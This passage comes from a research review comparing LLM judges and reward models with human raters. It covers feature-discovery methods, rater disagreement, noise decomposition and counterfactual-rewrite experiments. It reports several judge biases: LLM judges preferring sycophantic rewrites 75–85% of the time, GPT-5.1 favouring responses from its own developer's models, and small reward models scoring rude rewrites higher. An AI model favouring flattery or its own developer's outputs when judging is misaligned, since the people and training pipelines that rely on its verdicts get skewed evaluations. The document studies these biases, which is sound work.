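D is 1 if A shows the feature more and 0 if B does. L is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. For each pair, the method calculates the probability with D = 1 and with D = 0, keeping L fixed. The win-rate difference is the average gap between these two probabilities.

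On Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text has a win-rate difference of +19 points. Since the order of the responses is random, this means that when two responses are equally long, the one with more formatting wins about 59.5% of the time. Refusing the user's request has the largest effect, at −31 points, so a response that refuses wins only about 34% of the time against one that doesn't.

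WIMHF found both factors without starting from a list of factors, whereas the lists in PROFILE and LMSYS left out refusal. WIMHF also found that some preferences reverse from one dataset to another, and that many of its features match reasons the raters had written down.

### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues compared how well the 32 features and a reward model trained on the same data predicted people's preferences, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a random pair in which people preferred A gets a higher predicted probability for A than a random pair in which people preferred B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

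| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features capture nearly everything the reward model learned from Chatbot Arena but less than a third of what it learned from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that raters judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. One likely reason for the low share on HH-RLHF is that the features describe the responses and ignore the prompt. Whether a refusal is good depends on the request, but the regression gives refusal the same weight for every prompt. When Movva and colleagues let the full embeddings of prompt and response interact, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674,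 so the prompt explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

The WIMHF paper also compared its method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten factors from each dataset. Of the 50 factors per method, 43 of WIMHF's and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's significantly predicted people's choices. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method had found factors that the other lacked. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, Inverse Constitutional AI had more significant factors than WIMHF in the joint regression, 8 to 4.

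The factors from Inverse Constitutional AI were broader, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and on Chatbot Arena they included neither Markdown formatting nor the preference for unsafe responses. These omissions may come more from how the method ranks candidate principles than from how it finds them. Findeis and colleagues' 400 candidates included numbered lists, but the method ranks principles higher when they apply to nearly every pair.

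### Comparing three judges with people

WIMHF explains human choices. Wedgwood and colleagues used the same method to compare people with LLM judges, so theirs is the most direct attempt to discover the causes of disagreement. They combined 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and had three models pick the better response in each.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
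|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other two judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Picks the second response | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

The judges agree with each other much more often than with people, so they must share much of their disagreement with people. This could be partly because human choices are noisier than the judges' choices, since random variation in the human labels lowers every judge's agreement with them.

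Wedgwood and colleagues used one sparse autoencoder for the whole dataset, so they could calculate each feature's win-rate difference for people and for each judge. Several features on which people and judges differed concern refusal. The win-rate difference for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests was about six points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than for people. Claude was the only evaluator to mark responses down for expressing a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

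More surprisingly, all three judges favoured responses that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured ones that embrace flexibility and uncertainty.

The result for concreteness is better evidence of a real disagreement than the smaller penalty people gave to framing a situation in terms of personal growth. Random choices by an evaluator shrink all of its win-rate differences towards zero. If an evaluator picked at random in a fifth of the pairs, a true difference of 20 points would shrink to 16. Noisier human choices could therefore produce the smaller penalty even if people and judges had the same preference. But noise cannot turn a positive effect into a negative one, so it cannot explain the result for concreteness.

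Claude's habit of picking the second response has a similar effect. The order was random, so the habit doesn't favour any feature, but it makes Claude's other preferences look weaker than they are.

Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from models made by OpenAI, its own developer, at a rate 12 percentage points higher than people did. In about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active, and they suggest that this explains some of the gap. That is about twice the rate for the average feature, which is active in 12.5% of pairs because four of the 32 features are active in each pair. But GPT-5.1 gives less credit than people do for fulfilling harmful requests, so the explanation works only if the OpenAI response was usually the one that refused.

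### Factors that predict and factors with names

The five ways of extracting 32 factors that Wedgwood and colleagues tested trade matching descriptions against predictive power.

| Method | Factors with a matching description | AUC over the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive of 128 features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
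| PCA on a network trained on the verdicts | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained on the verdicts | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The last two methods start by training a small neural network to imitate a judge. The network gives each response a score, much as a reward model does, and its second-to-last layer outputs 32 numbers. One method then uses PCA to extract factors from these numbers, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder. Training only requires the layer to hold information that helps predict the verdict, and a single number can mix many properties. This may be why so few of the factors can be described.

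Wedgwood and colleagues take the network's higher scores as a sign that the link between embedding differences and verdicts is strongly nonlinear. Nonlinearity may not be the only cause, because the network also receives the prompt, which the first three methods ignore. Training on the verdicts could also have raised the scores, although the third method selects features by how well they predict the verdicts, and that barely helped.

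Some of the advantage could also be an artefact. The appendix describes a random split into training and test data for both the network and the regression that measures AUC, but does not state whether the two splits are the same. If they differ, the network was trained on the verdicts for many of the pairs in the final test.

If the scores are roughly right, the named factors explain less than half of these judges' predictable behaviour, so a developer who corrected a judge for every named factor would probably miss most of it. For GPT-5.1, the sparse autoencoder's gain over guessing is 0.11, against 0.31 for the trained network. Even that 0.11 comes from all 32 features, including the 14 without a reliable description.

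### Weak points in the comparison

Movva and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues both removed prompts that have an objectively correct answer. On such prompts, correctness may decide the choice between responses, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Removing them is sensible for studying matters of taste, but Wedgwood and colleagues' filter also excludes definitions, technical explanations and other factual questions. The results therefore can't show whether judges disagree with people because they miss errors, which is one of the more worrying reasons they might disagree. Correctness can also matter in the remaining prompts, such as requests for advice, where leaving it out could distort the findings about other factors.

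A second problem is that the formula for the win-rate differences contains only one feature at a time, plus length. Wedgwood and colleagues give this formula in their appendix, although they write in their main text that they hold other features constant. The same effect can then be attributed to several related features, as in PROFILE. Claude differs from people on three features related to refusals and disclaimers, and these may reflect one underlying preference counted three times.

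Movva and colleagues use the same one-feature formula, but they also tested features together. When they put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 remained significant. They also confirmed that Chatbot Arena users' preference for sexual content persists after controlling for refusal. Wedgwood and colleagues report no comparable check.

Wedgwood and colleagues' fidelity test is also easier to pass. They used 100 pairs in which a feature was strongly active, while Movva and colleagues drew 300 at random from all the pairs in which it was active. A description could fit the strongly active pairs well and the rest poorly, but the win-rate difference is calculated from all the pairs in which the feature is active.

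The results for specialised topics show the most serious problem. Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academic advice, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. They report that Reddit users often favoured self-directed action, such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment, while GPT-5.1 preferred answers that clarify facts or formal procedures. The win-rate difference for clarifying facts or procedures was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users. On the academic forum, users seemed to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 seemed to prefer long, formal ones.

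But GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of these pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, within about one point for this many pairs. Noisy votes cannot explain the result, because noise pushes agreement towards 50%, not below it. Either GPT-5.1's preferences are close to the opposite of Reddit users', or there is an error in the data, such as reversed human labels. Correcting reversed labels would raise agreement to about 70%, which is almost exactly the agreement on the main dataset.

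PROFILE makes a real reversal less plausible. Oh and colleagues used comments from the same academic forum as one of their three tasks, and concluded that LLM judges' priorities align strongly with people's when they evaluate responses. A judge that disagreed with people on 70% of pairs would tend to have factor scores with the opposite signs to theirs. The judges in PROFILE were older models, so both results could be right, but only if GPT-5.1 differs sharply from its predecessors.

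Wedgwood and colleagues treat the 30% as genuine disagreement and do not discuss a possible labeling error. If the labels are reversed, every human win-rate difference on the two forums has the wrong sign. Reddit users would then share GPT-5.1's preference for long, formal academic advice. The findings on legal and academic advice should not be relied on until someone checks the labels. The main dataset, where agreement is about 70%, shows no sign of this problem.

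### Factors written as code

Defining each factor as a short computer program can avoid vague descriptions. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. The code can then check any response for the factor without a language model.

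The method then tests whether each pattern occurs more often with one label than another. A pattern must pass this test on one part of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again on a held-out part. Its odds ratio must also be at least 1.5 in both parts. The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK for text classifiers, but also applied these steps to the chosen and rejected responses in the *RewardBench 2* benchmark. The patterns they found vary greatly between the benchmark's subsets.

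| Subset | Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of matching responses with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |

The baseline for the shares in the last column is 25% chosen and 75% rejected, because each prompt outside the Ties subset has one chosen and three rejected responses (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). The 47% chosen among responses with section headers is nearly twice the baseline, while the 82% rejected among long responses is only slightly above it. The contrast in the Focus subset comes from the shorter responses, since the odds ratio implies that only about 42% of those were rejected.

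So a reward model could do better than chance on the Focus subset just by preferring short responses. On the subset for following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. The subset may have no such shortcuts, or they may be too subtle for a line of code to capture.

The test does not establish Ravuru and Srivastava's claims that these patterns are spurious and that they recover known biases of reward models. An apology often accompanies a refusal, and refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request, so the Safety pattern could reflect what the subset is supposed to measure. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran no reward model on the benchmark, so the correlations describe its labels and cannot show which responses a reward model would score higher.

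Some patterns are coincidences specific to particular questions. In the Ties subset, where a prompt can have several correct answers, responses that named a Hogwarts house from *Harry Potter* were more likely to be chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to topic-specific noise. The pattern still passed the held-out test, perhaps because their split balances the labels but can put responses to the same question on both sides.

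The rest of their study shows that a strong correlation in the data can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was an absolute such as "always" in the first sentence and a negative such as "never" in the second. Sentence pairs with this pattern were usually contradictions. When they rewrote the sentences to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, neither classifier's predictions changed enough to pass their test. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so learning it may have done little to improve the classifiers' accuracy. Weaker but more common patterns, such as many shared words between the two sentences, affected both classifiers' predictions.

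## When human raters disagree among themselves

A win-rate difference for human raters is an average over everyone who rated the data, and those raters may want different things. The gap between a judge and human raters therefore depends on which raters and which dataset the researchers chose.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

WIMHF learns separate features for each dataset, so Movva and colleagues chose a common set of 12 general factors to compare datasets. They had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed each factor more in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets, then calculated win-rate differences as before.

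Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it lowered a response's chance of winning more than any other factor did. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters disliked them.

The features learned from each dataset show a similar split over refusals. Chatbot Arena users penalised refusals heavily, but on HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. The two features don't cover exactly the same requests, but the strongest examples on Chatbot Arena were also refusals of toxic requests.

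The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so these reversals don't prove that the raters have different tastes. The same person might enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike it in a conversation about abortion. Whether the raters or the prompts and responses explain the reversals, a judge that consistently scores jokes slightly higher could seem to overrate them on HH-RLHF and underrate them on Reddit.

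### Different raters, same responses

Having two groups rate the same responses removes this ambiguity. Narayanan examined the summarisation data in which one judge's scores tracked the ratings of three experts but not those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common rather than rating carelessly. But the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The crowd's ratings varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' ratings did distinguish between systems.

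A standard correction for noisy raters would miss this problem, since both groups were consistent. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the cause may be the procedure rather than their expertise.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts rated each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the raters within each group agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Noise alone could produce that figure. If all four raters had the same 80% chance of picking the better response, the groups would choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where each group agreed internally.

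Jha also ran three LLM judges on a sample of the data. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and Jha could not explain why. This is the opposite of Narayanan's result, so we can't assume that judges generally agree more with experts.

### Letting a factor's weight vary by rater

Comparing groups still averages over the individuals in each group. Community Alignment records who rated each pair, which let Movva and colleagues estimate how much individuals differ. They used a random-slopes model, a regression in which each rater has their own weight for a feature:

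P(rater a prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βₐz + γL))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, L is the difference in length, and βₐ is rater a's weight. The model assumes the weights follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means raters weigh the feature very differently. Estimated weights also vary by chance, especially for raters who rated few pairs, so the method accounts for the uncertainty in each weight when it estimates τ.

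Raters disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists (τ = 0.42). The next most divisive feature was answering requests for drafted text in prose instead of an outline or template (τ = 0.22). Paragraphs were the least popular feature in the dataset overall, but the model estimates that 18% of raters preferred them.

If 18% of a bell curve with this spread lies above zero, the average weight is about −0.38. A rater one standard deviation above the average is then almost indifferent, at 0.04, and a rater one standard deviation below it strongly dislikes paragraphs, at −0.80. A judge with a weight of −0.38 would match the average rater exactly, but it would favour lists and so disagree with the 18% of raters who favour paragraphs.

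The differences seem to be stable traits of the raters. Movva and colleagues fitted this one weight separately for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's choices in other conversations, but only by about 1%.

### More than one reasonable rating

A single rater may also find several ratings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks use forced choice, which records only one of the reasonable ratings. The alternative is to ask raters for a response set, which includes every rating they consider reasonable.

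Suppose people and two judges label 100 chatbot responses as toxic or not toxic. They all agree that 20 are toxic and 60 are not. The other 20 are borderline.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable labels for the 20 borderline responses | Both | Only "not toxic" | Both |
| Label under forced choice | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with people under forced choice | | 100% | 80% |
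| Responses that could reasonably count as toxic | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement with people on which those are | | 80% | 100% |

A developer who wants to block everything that could reasonably count as toxic should use Judge 2, even though Judge 1 looks perfect when raters must pick one option. Judge 1 would let through 20 responses that people would block.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that response sets cannot be recovered from forced-choice data unless the task instructions specify what to do when several ratings seem reasonable. They also compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. When the judges were measured by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's.

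That reversal is partly hypothetical, because the human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values taken from the judges. On a fluency task, the estimated chance that a judge that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The experiments show that forced-choice data can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but measuring how often this happens would require human response sets, which nobody collected.

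The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions for using it. If forced-choice data already exists, collecting ratings both with and without this option for about 100 items provides most of the benefit.

### Experts rating code

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 people with software engineering experience compared 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

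Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 for commenting. Two people choosing uniformly at random on the six-point scale would differ by 1.94 on average.

Five language models then rated the same pairs. Most used the ends of the scale far more than the experts did. GPT-5-mini was the exception, and gave each rating about as often as the experts did (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical). But on individual pairs, its rating was 1.85 points from the experts' mean, the second-largest distance of the five.

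Mokhova and colleagues measured the experts against one another but the models against the experts' mean, so the models' distances are not directly comparable with the experts' 1.74. On one pair that differed in commenting, the experts gave 5, 1 and 1, so they differed from one another by 2.67 on average. GPT-5-mini gave 3, which is 0.67 from their mean but 2 points from each expert's score.

A model's average distance from individual experts is always at least its distance from the experts' mean. GPT-5-mini was 1.85 from that mean, so it agreed with individual experts no better than they agreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder were closer to the mean, at 1.49 and 1.25, and we can't tell from the data whether the same is true of them.

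The models' own preferences were also inconsistent. In an earlier test, 13 models chose between two coding styles described in words, then between snippets written in those styles. GPT-5-mini's two choices matched in only 25% of cases. Qwen3-8B's matched in 90%, but it never chose the same option when the two swapped places, so it was choosing by position.

### Predicting how people divide

When people disagree about an item, a good set of LLM judges might at least split in similar proportions. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this by comparing the share of 32 models that chose each label with the share of people who did. Many people had labelled each item, usually for how one sentence relates logically to another.

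The study measured the models' error as the number of human labels that would give the same error. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. Estimating those shares from one random person's label gives an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and using m people's labels reduces it to 0.54/m. If all 32 models chose the most popular label, the models' shares would be 100%, 0% and 0%, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The models would then be worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about 2.1 human labels, even though their labels wouldn't show that 40% of people disagree.

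The real panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the three tasks. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would raise the highest of these figures only to about 4.0. The exact figures may not apply to preferences between chatbot responses, but they suggest that a panel of judges is a poor substitute for asking more people.

Training can help a model represent disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to produce a distribution of scores for each response, and reports that this distribution more often has several peaks when human ratings are divided.

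### Judges that disagree with themselves

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings, and measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

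Turning off random sampling makes the runs identical but no more accurate. On a test of whether summaries are consistent with their sources, Qwen3 scored 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on average with it, and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs.

Repeating a run cannot reveal errors caused by a fixed part of the set-up. Jha kept the prompt, temperature and random seed the same and changed only the output format, from a structured JSON object to a bare label. The judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items. Of the verdicts that flipped between the two responses, 146 moved from A to B and 3 from B to A, a split far too uneven to be random.

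### Splitting a measured gap

A judge and a human rater can disagree because either one's choices are noisy, because raters differ from one another, or because the judge differs systematically from the average rater. The invented rates below show how to separate these causes.

| Comparison on the same pairs | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and a human rater | 34% |
| Two human raters | 28% |
| One human rater, asked twice | 16% |
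| Judge, run twice | 10% |

The judge disagrees with raters six percentage points more often than raters disagree with one another. This gap understates the judge's systematic difference from raters, because the judge is less noisy than a person.

Suppose the judge prefers response A in a given pair with probability p, a rater prefers it with probability q, and all choices are independent. The chance that they disagree is

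p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are noise. Each is half the chance that the judge or the rater would contradict their own earlier choice, so together they contribute (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points. Averaged over raters, the last term is the raters' spread around their average plus the judge's squared distance from that average. The spread is half the difference between the disagreement rate for two raters and the rate for one rater asked twice, or (28 − 16) / 2 = 6 points. The judge's squared distance is the remaining 34 − 13 − 6 = 15 points, so the systematic disagreement is more than twice the estimate from the simple comparison.

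Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks lack data on how consistent human raters are with themselves. Calculating the systematic part doesn't require this data (34 − 10/2 − 28/2 = 15). Only separating human noise from differences among raters requires asking the same people twice.

The calculation needs individual ratings because a majority label hides some of the human variation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that using a majority label raised Krippendorff's alpha between models and people by 0.08. The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. On three software engineering benchmarks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that the best judges scored lower overall than a human held out from the panel. Varying the order of the responses between runs keeps a judge's position bias out of the systematic part.

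The 15 points compare the judge only with the average rater. For a single factor, the random-slopes model also shows where a judge's weight falls among the individual raters' weights. In Community Alignment, a judge with a weight of 0 for paragraphs would be about 0.9 standard deviations above the average rater, well within the range of human taste. A weight of 0.5 would be higher than about 98% of the raters' weights.

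## Experiments that rewrite a response and score it again

Correlations in preference data cannot separate a factor from whatever usually accompanies it, and more data of the same kind may not help. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves this for a simple model of a panel of LLM judges. In the model, each judge's score is a weighted sum of two hidden quantities, the response's quality and a surface property such as formatting. Swapping the two sets of weights leaves the distribution of scores the same, so even an unlimited number of scores could not show which hidden quantity is quality.

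An experiment can isolate the effect of one factor on a score. Researchers edit a response to add or remove that factor, change as little else as possible, and score the edited copy, called a counterfactual rewrite, with the same reward model or judge. If quality and everything else stay the same, the difference between the two scores is the factor's effect.

The average effect of a factor is the mean, over many prompts, of

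r(response with the factor) − r(same response without it)

If adding headings to four responses changes their scores by 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4, the average effect is 0.4.

The two versions of a response should differ only in the factor being tested, so they must share their facts, tone, mistakes and, unless length is the factor, their length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactuals of text intractable and approximates them with rewrites by a language model. For some factors, even an approximation is hard to get. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that a controlled test of whether judges favour their own answers is difficult, because rewriting a response in another model's style tends to change its quality.

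### Edits that flip a preference

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's choice between two responses by looking for edits that reverse it. It uses 15 attributes chosen in advance, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, appropriateness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in each response, then rewrites the response around those words, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one better. This gives 30 rewrites per pair.

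The reward model scores each rewrite, and the method compares that score with the score of the other, unedited response. A rewrite is a counterfactual if it flips the model's preference and a semifactual if the preference stays the same.

In one pair, the first response declined to give private information about a phone number and the second tried to identify the number's owner. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the first response. One model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate in tone, less relevant or less assertive. The other model's preference flipped only when the edits targeted private information or informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice, which the original scores could not have shown.

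They also count, over many pairs, how often each attribute's rewrites flip the preference. On a dataset about harmful requests, one of three reward models was especially sensitive to harmlessness and to whether the response avoided answering. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, so the result makes sense.

The method revealed an unexpected failure. GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?" to make them less appropriate. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of these original and rewritten replies, and three small reward models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of them. Two larger models, each with eight billion parameters, did so in 30% and 15%.

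That result is easy to interpret because the edit is so small, but the flip rates are harder. Whether a preference flips depends on how far apart the two scores originally were, so an effect of 0.3 points flips a pair that is 0.2 apart, while an effect of 2 doesn't flip a pair that is 3 apart. GPT-4o also had instructions to make the edited response better or worse than the other one overall, so a flip after a "clarity" edit may come from some other damage to the response.

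An attribute's importance also depends on whether GPT-4o edits the preferred or the rejected response. For each reward model and dataset, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by flip rate separately for the two kinds of edit. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two lists ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure the average effect directly and correct for side effects of the rewriting. GPT-4o tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting even when told to change nothing else. In one example, a reward model scored a film review full of typos at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-point rise came from the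 corrected typos.

RATE uses GPT-4o to rewrite a response, then to rewrite that rewrite, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. It doesn't use the original's score because the original lacks the corrections GPT-4o makes when rewriting.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 4 points to a gloomy response with no typos, adds 0.5 for a cheerful tone and subtracts 1 for typos. Every original response has typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

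| | Gloomy original | Cheerful original |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Score after reversing the tone | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Score after restoring the tone | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Effect of cheerfulness from one rewrite | 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 | 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5 |
| Effect of cheerfulness from two rewrites | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 |

If 80% of the originals are gloomy, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, more than twice the true effect. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.5, which is correct. With equal numbers of gloomy and cheerful originals, the single-rewrite errors would cancel and that estimate would also be 0.5, so a single-rewrite method can look accurate on one dataset and be wrong on another.

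Reber and colleagues proved that two rewrites give the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction. This fails if the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one. Only the longer text then has headings, so RATE counts the reward for headings as a reward for length.

RATE also assumes that the side effects of rewriting change the score by the same amount whether or not the factor is present. If a reward model rewards cheerfulness only in clean text, RATE measures the effect for clean text, even if the originals were full of typos.

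Reber and colleagues tested RATE where they knew the answer by adding typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect a reward model's score. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite and naive estimates both became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. The naive estimate compares the average scores of responses with and without the factor. In a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE's stayed near zero.

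On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also evaluated a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce the length bias and other biases of an earlier model. RATE's estimates indicate that length bias fell less than the naive estimates suggest, and that the newer model may now penalise complexity.

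The paper's appendix prints eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, with scores for the original, the rewrite, and the rewrite of that rewrite. One is a casual, mostly lower-case explanation of how the controls of shooting games developed. It scored 0.117, then 0.155 after GPT-4o lengthened it, and 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 points when the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Over all eight answers, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to establish how much the model rewards length, but the second rewrite clearly makes a substantial difference to the estimate.

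### The same pairs shown to people

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites to compare reward models with people, which RATE alone does not do. Their dataset, Preference Model Perturbations, has 100 queries for each of five factors: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the factor, then rewrote that version to weaken it. Four reward models, three LLM judges and three people per pair chose between the two rewrites.

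The skew rate is the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with more of the factor. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate, so a strong preference for structure on these queries is not a bias by this measure.

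The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it in about half the pairs. The reward models chose it about as often as people did.

These results seem to contradict those of Maia Polo and colleagues, who used their regression method, Bridge, and found that people favour length more than judges do. But the two studies measure different things as "length". In ordinary data, a longer answer often has more content, even after a regression adjusts for the other listed factors. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which mostly produces padding. People may well like longer answers but dislike padding. Reber and colleagues point out more generally that changing the rewrite instruction changes the factor under study.

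Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. It averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness in the reward models. This rate is less informative than the skew rates because the majorities were often narrow. The agreement figures for length imply that all three raters chose the same version in only 14 (16%) of the 89 pairs that had a majority winner. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, or 14% if they could also choose a tie. People leaned towards the shorter version overall, but chance seems to have largely decided which version won a particular pair, so no model could match these labels closely.

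For the same reason, an evaluator can favor a trait about as often as people do and still often disagree with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did but differed from the majority in 40.6% of pairs.

The edits may also have changed more than the named factor. In the vagueness example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled topics that looks like a list. The reward models strongly prefer structured text. If GPT-4o often added labels when making answers vaguer and removed them when making answers more specific, some of the apparent preference for vagueness is a preference for structure. Rewriting twice cannot cancel this side effect.

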